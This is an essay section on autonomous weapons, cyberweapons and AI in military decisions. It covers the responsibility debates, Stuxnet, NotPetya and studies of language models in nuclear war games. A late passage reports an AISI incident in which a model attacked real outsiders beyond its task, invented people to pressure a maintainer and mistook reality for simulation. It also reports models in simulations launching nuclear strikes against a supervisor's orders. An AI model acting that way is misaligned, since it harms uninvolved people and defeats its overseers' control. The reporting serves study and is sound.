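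Armed forces can also overstate their success. After the Gulf War, the Army estimated that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage and argued that Patriots had destroyed hardly any Scuds. Government auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements, though the rest did not necessarily fail. Besides its effect at Dhahran, the decision not to attach recorders left little data, which made the dispute very hard to settle.

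The case for automated defence has become stronger since then. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night. Israel said its forces and their allies stopped 99% of them, and nobody died. The 99% figure is Israel's own, but so few casualties are hard to explain without a very effective defence. No group of people could have tracked so many targets and assigned weapons to them by hand.

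Conditions for automatic fire were also much better during that attack than in the Gulf in 1988 or Iraq in 2003. Many of the objects in the sky were real threats, and Israel and Jordan had closed their airspace to airliners before most of them arrived. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation, had similarly recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because a ship's crew was unlikely to mistake an aircraft at that height for an attacker.

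## Arguments for and against letting weapons choose their targets

Most automatic defences fire at missiles and aircraft, often in places with few civilians. Since about 2004, engineers, philosophers and soldiers have argued about weapons with a harder task, choosing which people, vehicles and buildings to attack on the ground. Much of this argument predates such weapons, so it is often about what they could do in principle.

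### Ronald Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The laws of war require soldiers to tell civilians from combatants (distinction). They also forbid attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot could follow these rules better than people do, though he does not expect it to follow them perfectly.

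Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man in a doorway reach for something may die if he waits to find out what it is. A robot can wait until the man fires, because a commander can accept the loss of a robot. A robot also feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and can combine information faster. Arkin thinks it could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes, and that soldiers might behave better beside a robot that reports crimes.

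Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% said they had hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property without need. Seventeen percent thought that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

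The survey is good evidence that anger matters, but it did not measure unlawful killings. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, punishment and military usefulness. A government with those aims could program a robot to pursue them, and it would not refuse. Arkin also treats soldiers' reluctance to shoot as a failing, though it can save civilians' lives. He cites a claim, which historians doubt, that only 15% of American soldiers in the Second World War fired at the enemy.

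Arkin's point about self-protection is his best, but it supports remotely controlled weapons just as well. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger either, and a person still chooses the target.

Arkin also designed a safeguard he called an ethical governor. One program proposes an attack, and the governor compares it with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. It permits the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it, so the default is to hold fire. Engineers can read and check such rules. But a rule against attacking hospitals works only if another program has already recognised the building as a hospital. Arkin included distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

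The US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) concluded that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties if designed, tested and used properly.

### Noel Sharkey's objection, and what recent AI has changed

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. He called for a ban.

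The first was adequate sensing. In 2012, a robot's cameras and infrared sensors could detect a human being but not much more, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. This part of the objection is now much weaker because programs can pick out people, vehicles and weapons in video from a moving drone. How accurately they do so in battle is an empirical question.

The second was a definition of a civilian. Sharkey reasoned that a computer needs a procedure written out in full, and that lawyers have no definition that a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A machine-learning program can learn a category from labelled examples without a definition, but somebody has to label the examples correctly. This is easy for tanks but much harder for people, because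 a photograph of a fighter with a rifle may look just like one of a farmer guarding his animals. Labellers then have to guess, and the program learns their guesses.

The third was common sense. Sharkey suspected that no computer could ever match human judgement in this, though he allowed that he might be surprised. His suspicion now looks far too pessimistic, because models that handle both images and text can explain why a crowd carrying a long box is probably a funeral. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) went further, stating that a robot could not understand the intentions that distinguish a frightened civilian from an attacker. But people also have to infer intentions from behaviour, and a machine could in principle do the same.

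Sometimes the behaviour a weapon can observe is not enough to determine whether a person is a lawful target. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many states still consider it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. Recent AI has also done little to help identify enemies who deliberately dress and behave like civilians.

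Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least damage. If 200 children are in a school near a target, software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, and AI has made the least difference here. A language model can discuss the question sensibly, but there is no agreed answer to check its judgment against, as there is when software identifies a tank in a picture, and the same is true of a human commander's judgment. Sharkey wanted a person to decide partly because a person can be held accountable for the decision.

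He also objected to calling robots humane or ethical. If a court made the owner of a cold care home install a thermostat, nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He was right about the words, but Arkin could drop them and still predict that armies using such robots will kill fewer civilians unlawfully.

### Robert Sparrow's responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of blaming anyone for what a learning machine does. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

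Sparrow considered whether to blame the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery, but did not control the choice of target if the machine really chooses its own. Sparrow thought punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

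His other premise was that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death. He considered this the minimum respect owed to the enemy, and thought relatives deserve to know who killed their family member and why. An army that uses such a machine would therefore be unfair either to the dead or to the officer it blames instead of the machine. Sparrow compared the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act against orders but not mature enough to take the blame.

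Sparrow's argument is about machines that form their own plans, which are much less hypothetical now than in 2007. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of that time were still like artillery, so it does not cover the Harpy.

Several philosophers reply that the officer has more control than Sparrow allows. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders cannot control whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon decided whether it would threaten anyone, even if the machine selected the targets. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility throughout the chain of command. Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks some person is plainly responsible in almost all cases for the decision to deploy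 the weapon and for what follows.

These replies work well when the commander could have foreseen the harm. If a weapon often does terrible things that nobody can predict, using it is reckless, and the commander deserves blame. If good evidence shows that it rarely does, the remaining cases are more like accidents, which Sparrow accepted as a regrettable part of war. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest for a new weapon, when nobody yet knows how often it will do such things.

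Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew, or should have known, of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that most commanders would escape this liability when a weapon chooses its own targets, because a machine has no criminal intent and so commits no crime for them to prevent. Prosecutors could charge a commander directly for launching the weapon, but they would usually have to prove what the commander knew or intended.

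In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would give senior officials a strong reason for caution. Sparrow could answer that someone who volunteers to take the blame still did not commit the act.

Another reply is to make states pay. Under the 1977 protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if nobody had criminal intent. The case of Iran Air 655 is a partial precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, although the Navy had found nobody culpable and the government admitted no liability.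 Such payments help families and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, but they do not meet Sparrow's demand for a person who can answer for the death. A government that refuses to pay is also hard to sue.

Sparrow later put more weight on respect. In *Robots and Respect*, he conceded that the case for treating these weapons as evil in themselves was weaker than some critics had claimed, but thought it strong enough to justify a ban. A 2016 response with the same main title argued that autonomous weapons do not really differ morally from accepted ones on this point. For example, a gunner who shells a distant trench does not consider the men in it as individuals either.

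### Paul Scharre's argument from operational risk

Suppose that Arkin is right and an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that it could still be more dangerous, because of how much harm it can do before a person corrects it. His argument amounts roughly to this:

wrongful attacks ≈ weapons with the fault × attacks per hour × hours until someone stops them

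Ammunition limits how many wrong targets a faulty autonomous weapon can attack. For example, a hypothetical faulty drone carries six missiles and attacks a wrong target every ten minutes. If an operator stops it after 20 minutes, it makes two attacks, but if nobody can reach it by radio, it makes six. If 100 drones share the fault and nobody can reach any of them, they make 600.

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

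| Weapon | What a person chooses | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | An area | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | Each radar | Many hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask | An area | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

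The Harpy can hit only one target, but it has far more time than the HARM to find a wrong one, and its users may not be able to call it back. If a person must approve each attack, they can refuse the next one after seeing a bad result, although the first may still be wrong.

Scharre also argues that identical machines repeat the same fault. Soldiers differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. His example is eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The programmers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. Scharre cites figures showing that rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors,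 though most would do little harm. NASA got the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines down to zero errors, but Scharre considers its labour-intensive method impractical for programs with millions of lines.

A fault shared by every copy of a weapon can make the weapon look either more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose that 100 human crews each have a 1% chance of making a wrongful attack on any day. Over 200 days they will make about 200, an average of one a day. Now suppose that 100 identical drones are faultless except on one day in those 200, when each makes one wrongful attack. The drones make half as many wrongful attacks, but all on the same day. A month-long trial would probably find no fault at all. Whether 100 mistakes at once are worse than 200 spread over months depends on the situation, but during a crisis between nuclear powers, 100 at once could start a war.

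One good objection to Scharre's argument is that people's mistakes are not independent either, because soldiers share training, maps and intelligence. Engineers can also correct a shared fault in every machine with one update, although at Dhahran the update arrived a day late. Armies can limit the area, ammunition and running time of a weapon, or give different software to different units. The argument supports limits like these as much as it supports human approval.

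Human intervention can also make things worse. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of launching an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they do. The pilot watches and remains responsible. The example is strong for tasks like a launch, which crews have repeated many thousands of times, with no enemy interfering and an immediate result, but choosing targets in a city is a very different task.

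### How often do people get it wrong?

People make fatal mistakes without autonomous weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. On February 17, the crew of an Apache helicopter misread the position of two American armoured vehicles. An officer on the ground cleared the crew to fire, and they killed two soldiers. CNA (2017), a research organisation that advises the American military, found that persistent trouble getting advanced systems to work together had increased the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, even though technology was supposed to prevent such mistakes.

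On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved off course to avoid a possible missile, so its targeting system pointed to an empty field, and the crew instead chose the hospital, which was nearby and seemed to match a verbal description of the target. When the aircraft returned to its original path, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. Psychologists call this tendency to reject a machine's correct output algorithm aversion. MSF telephoned American officers about 12 minutes into the attack, which lasted roughly half an hour, so a human crew can also do a great deal of harm before anyone stops it.

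On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and what analysts took for explosives being loaded into the car were probably containers of water. An Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

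Arkin's reasons explain only part of this. The drone operators in the Kabul case were in no physical danger and had hours to watch the car. A machine would not have been anxious about another bombing, but it could have chosen the same car if it had been instructed to look for a white Corolla and heavy containers.

The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz and nobody over Kabul, and nobody faced criminal charges for either attack. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, uses such gaps in accountability to argue against Sparrow. In Bo's summary, Heller argues that a lack of accountability for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for soldiers. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. An analyst, a commander and a pilot can each blame the information they received from someone else, and AI adds more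 people and programs to the chain that passes this information along.

No figures exist to show whether machines or people make more of these mistakes. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the Gulf War, 24% of American battle deaths. That percentage is not an error rate, because it depends on how many Americans Iraq killed. If Iraq had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been only 3% of the total. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often soldiers considered firing at their own side and held back, which nobody recorded.

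Armed forces also fail to count many of their mistakes. The Pentagon first described the Kabul strike as a success against terrorists, and admitted the truth after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements. Bo points out that a machine's accuracy rate comes from a particular sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. There is no agreement on how many errors are too many, and medical studies suggest that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people.

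Bo's more basic objection is that the decisions being compared are seldom purely human or purely mechanical. The Kunduz crew used a targeting system, and programmers and data labellers shape what an autonomous weapon does. A fairer test would give whole teams the same cases, including many in which the right decision is not to fire, and the testers would know what every target really was. CNA (2018) similarly urged diplomats to focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control for its own sake. No such test has settled whether these weapons can outperform people, which *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article, still describes as an ongoing debate.

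### What it means to trust an opaque weapon

Armies will have to decide whether to trust such weapons before that debate is settled. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood examines what "trust" means, drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word in two main ways. Performance trust is the belief that someone or something is capable and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that they are sincere and ethical.

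A weapon can deserve trust to destroy its targets but not to spare civilians. In one of Wood's examples, a system finds and destroys enemy vehicles very reliably but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another system destroys fewer vehicles because its designers made it hold back when civilians might die. A test that counts only destroyed vehicles would rank the first system higher. Wood adds that trust depends on the job, since a drone that suits an army at war may be useless to peacekeepers.

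Many AI systems are opaque, meaning their users cannot follow how they reach a result. Wood argues that this does not rule out trust, because people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. Users can come to trust an opaque system's performance if it works well in many different tests.

Testing can show that a weapon is reliable, but it takes a great many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, it could still make 3,000 mistakes in a million encounters with civilians. The estimate also holds only if the encounters resemble the trials, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Wood and colleagues regard this kind of reliability as the main concern for weapons with limited autonomy.

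Tests are much less helpful for establishing moral trust. Wood tentatively suggests that one might call a system ethical if it always holds fire when targets are unclear. Sharkey's thermostat example is a good reason to place that trust in people instead. Soldiers would then need to know who set the weapon's limit on danger to civilians and who can change it.

Wood proposes treating the people who use these weapons as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A dog's mind is opaque too, but a good handler learns when it is likely to misbehave and takes responsibility for letting it off the leash. Handlers of AI systems would help train them, try to trick them into mistakes, and refuse to use them where the danger to civilians was too great. This answers much of Sparrow's argument, provided that handlers have the authority to refuse. Without that authority, an army could use them as scapegoats.

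Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Soldiers can become too attached to machines, and he cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. A network can also spread one system's mistake to many others, which does not happen with dogs. A handler's experience with a dog stays useful because the dog changes slowly, but a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, and its handler may not discover how until the next attack.

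## Cyberweapons and automated escalation, 2010 to 2026

A missile that hits the wrong building does its damage once, but a program that copies itself can spread to thousands of computers its makers never considered, and they may have no way to stop it. They often do not know what those computers do, because a network address does not show whether a machine stores a shop's accounts or a hospital's blood tests. The victims may not know who attacked them, since hackers usually work through computers they have taken over in other countries, whereas a missile's wreckage often shows who made it.

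Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, told Wired magazine that NSA hackers accidentally cut most of Syria off from the internet in 2012. He said they disabled a Syrian router, a machine that directs internet traffic, while trying to plant spying software in it. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes his account that the hackers could not repair the router remotely and that somebody joked they could always blame Israel if caught. Snowden had heard the story from an intelligence officer, and the NSA has not confirmed it.

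### Stuxnet outside Natanz

Stuxnet, the program that broke centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz, spread widely but did little damage elsewhere. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, though neither has admitted this. Iran kept the plant's control computers off the internet, so Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks and through local networks. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

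On nearly all the computers it infected, Stuxnet did nothing except try to spread further. Its main attack began only if it found at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors, made by either of two manufacturers and running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised their frequency to 1,410 hertz and later lowered it to 2 hertz. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, probably because of Stuxnet. The oil company Chevron also found Stuxnet on its network but reported no damage.

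Stuxnet's target profile had to be strict because real targets were rare. If the profile had wrongly matched one infected computer in a thousand, Stuxnet would have sabotaged about 100 computers.

Symantec's evidence suggests that Stuxnet's designers released it outside Natanz. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and the logs led back to five Iranian organisations outside the plant, which the attackers apparently used as a way in. If so, the designers should have expected it to spread. People familiar with the operation gave The New York Times a different account, in which a programming error let Stuxnet out of Natanz on an engineer's laptop.

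### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya also spread by itself, but it wrecked almost every computer it reached. On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russia's military intelligence service sent it out through the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. A foreign company was exposed if even one of its offices in Ukraine had the program. Inside a company's network, NotPetya moved from computer to computer through a flaw in Windows, using a hacking tool leaked from the NSA. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it into computers whose owners had fixed the flaw. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

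| Company | Business | Approximate loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | 870 |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | Deliveries | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | 384 |
| Maersk | Shipping | 300 |
| Mondelez | Food | 188 |

The White House roughly estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost access to patient records and postponed some operations. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, so the hackers either failed to foresee where it would spread or did not care. Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denies responsibility.

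### Whether cyberattacks have killed anyone

No public investigation has firmly attributed a death to a state cyberattack. The documented harm consists of lost data and money, broken equipment, disrupted medical care and power cuts. One power cut in December 2015 left about 230,000 Ukrainians without electricity for up to six hours. The pagers that killed people in Lebanon in 2024 exploded because they contained explosives, not because they were hacked.

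Criminal attacks on hospitals have been linked to deaths more closely than military cyberweapons have. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to drive to another city because hackers had disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital, but concluded that the delay had not caused her death. In 2025 a London hospital trust found that an attack on its blood-testing provider a year earlier was one of several factors in a patient's death, because it had delayed a test result. Health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated from death rates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate cannot identify individual victims, but if it is roughly right, NotPetya could also have killed patients without anyone being able to prove it.

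### Automatic retaliation and the flash crash

Retaliation for a cyberattack could do far more harm than the attack, especially if a machine retaliates against the wrong country. In an interview with Wired, Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, it would have looked for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and fired back without human involvement. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes Wired's description of the programme as "in the works". The public evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account, and nothing public shows that the NSA finished or used it.

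Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where they are. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) quotes his example of somebody in China who makes an attack seem to come from Russia, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". An attacker who had taken over the hospital's computers would not need to fake the attack's origin, because the harmful traffic would come from the hospital.

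According to a Ukrainian security company, NotPetya brought down a large bank's network in 45 seconds. That is too fast for a person to respond, which is a good argument for blocking harmful traffic automatically, especially since a person can undo a mistaken block a few minutes later. It does little to justify automatic retaliation. Supporters of launch on warning could argue that missiles might not survive long enough to launch later, but a country that waits a week to identify a hacker will usually still be able to hit back.

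Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which rival countries' automated systems respond to one another faster than their leaders can follow. He took the idea from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and soon regained most of it. Regulators traced the crash to a program an investment company was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other companies' high-speed programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which made trading look busy. If such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the first program would speed up from 900 sales a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared. Some researchers doubt that the large sale was the main cause, and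 prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing by placing orders he never meant to fill.

In one respect, the comparison makes war look safer than it is. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile countries have no equivalent body that can pause the fighting, and nobody can undo the destruction of a power station.

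The comparison with automated trading is too alarming in other respects. Trading programs are already connected to the same market, while hackers may spend months getting into a system before they can damage it. An automatic counterattack could therefore work within seconds only against systems that hackers had already entered. Governments have also reacted much more slowly and mildly than trading programs do. The United States responded publicly to NotPetya with sanctions in March 2018, almost nine months after the attack. A flash war would require at least two governments to automate retaliation, and none has announced doing so.

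### AI agents in cyber operations

AI agents are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step themselves. Armed forces mostly describe using them for defence and planning. The US Army's cyber command has tested AI that monitors its own networks for intruders, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In 2025 the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project in which agents help staff officers draft plans and test them in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have also built command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains.

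Governments disclose much less about attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but its reports sometimes included passwords that did not work. An attacker who relies on such reports could easily misjudge what a target is or whether an operation has succeeded.

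An agent can also attack a target that nobody gave it, as happened in July 2026 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and invented people to pressure the person in charge, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

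The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task. But the agent also attacked outsiders in runs where it had what it needed, so the mistaken instructions do not fully explain what happened. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, so the attacks were partly the result of a specification error. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days before.

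Later experiments suggest that the main attack was not a fluke. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 continued even after researchers told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. In separate incidents, Anthropic found that its models similarly disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet.

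This evidence shows a difference from Stuxnet, whose designers wrote down the conditions for an attack and could check them beforehand. An agent may not choose its target until the operation is under way. The evidence does not show how often a military agent would attack the wrong target. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a warning by the policy researcher Chris Meserole that if another country mistook such an accident for aggression, the crisis would be exceedingly difficult to calm. They add that a government will have trouble persuading anyone that it was an accident if it cannot explain why its AI failed or guarantee that it will not fail again.

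### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises to see what an AI adviser might recommend in a real one. The simulations test what a machine does when its instructions reward winning. They differ from the war games that Wiener feared because the models do not train on them.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each game, the same model played all eight. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x, and scored them with a formula:

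score = 2ˣ − 4

A peaceful gesture (x = 1) scores −2, posturing (x = 3) scores 4 and a nuclear attack (x = 6) scores 60. One nuclear attack therefore counts as much as 15 acts of posturing.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the game. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in 7% of its actions. When games began with a cyberattack instead, the average score rose for two of the four safety-trained models and fell for the other two.

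These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They also acknowledged that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this with a small model, Mistral 7B, in a similar game. Making its output less random cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result is encouraging, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

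Newer models have not solved the problem. Fujimoto and Benz summarise Xu and colleagues' 2025 study of 12 models, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices and models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

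At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how readily the model used these weapons.

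Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player about the mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23%, for Zhipu's GLM.

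Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted 15.7 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47%

Decisions within a game are not really independent, and 47% is only about half of 95%. Differences in the situations and the models probably explain the rest of the gap. But the calculation shows why a low rate per answer is not very reassuring if leaders consult a model repeatedly during a crisis.

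The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An officer would have to ask the same question several times to notice this. But consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also chose nuclear use most often.

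Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When their side was already winning, the launch rate in English ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for GPT-5.2 and three others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised its rate from 40% to 93%.

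| Experiment | What the models had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Govern eight countries for 14 days | 0% to 0.2% of actions by safety-trained models, in games that began without a conflict |
| Payne | Lead one of two rival powers for up to 40 turns | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move when already winning (English) | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model |

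These rates may be a poor guide to real use. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The multiple-choice questions left out options a real adviser could suggest, such as consulting allies or waiting for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. A military system with its own instructions and documents might also behave differently.

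Most of these experiments also lack a human comparison, so they cannot show whether a model would give worse advice than a general. One exception is a war game run by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

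Aggressive play is a concern even if the model knows it is playing a game. Such a model would be safe in a real crisis only if it could tell the crisis from a game, and in the tests of Mythos 5, the model often treated real people as part of a simulation.

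## Machine recognition of targets, from Project Maven to Ukraine's drones

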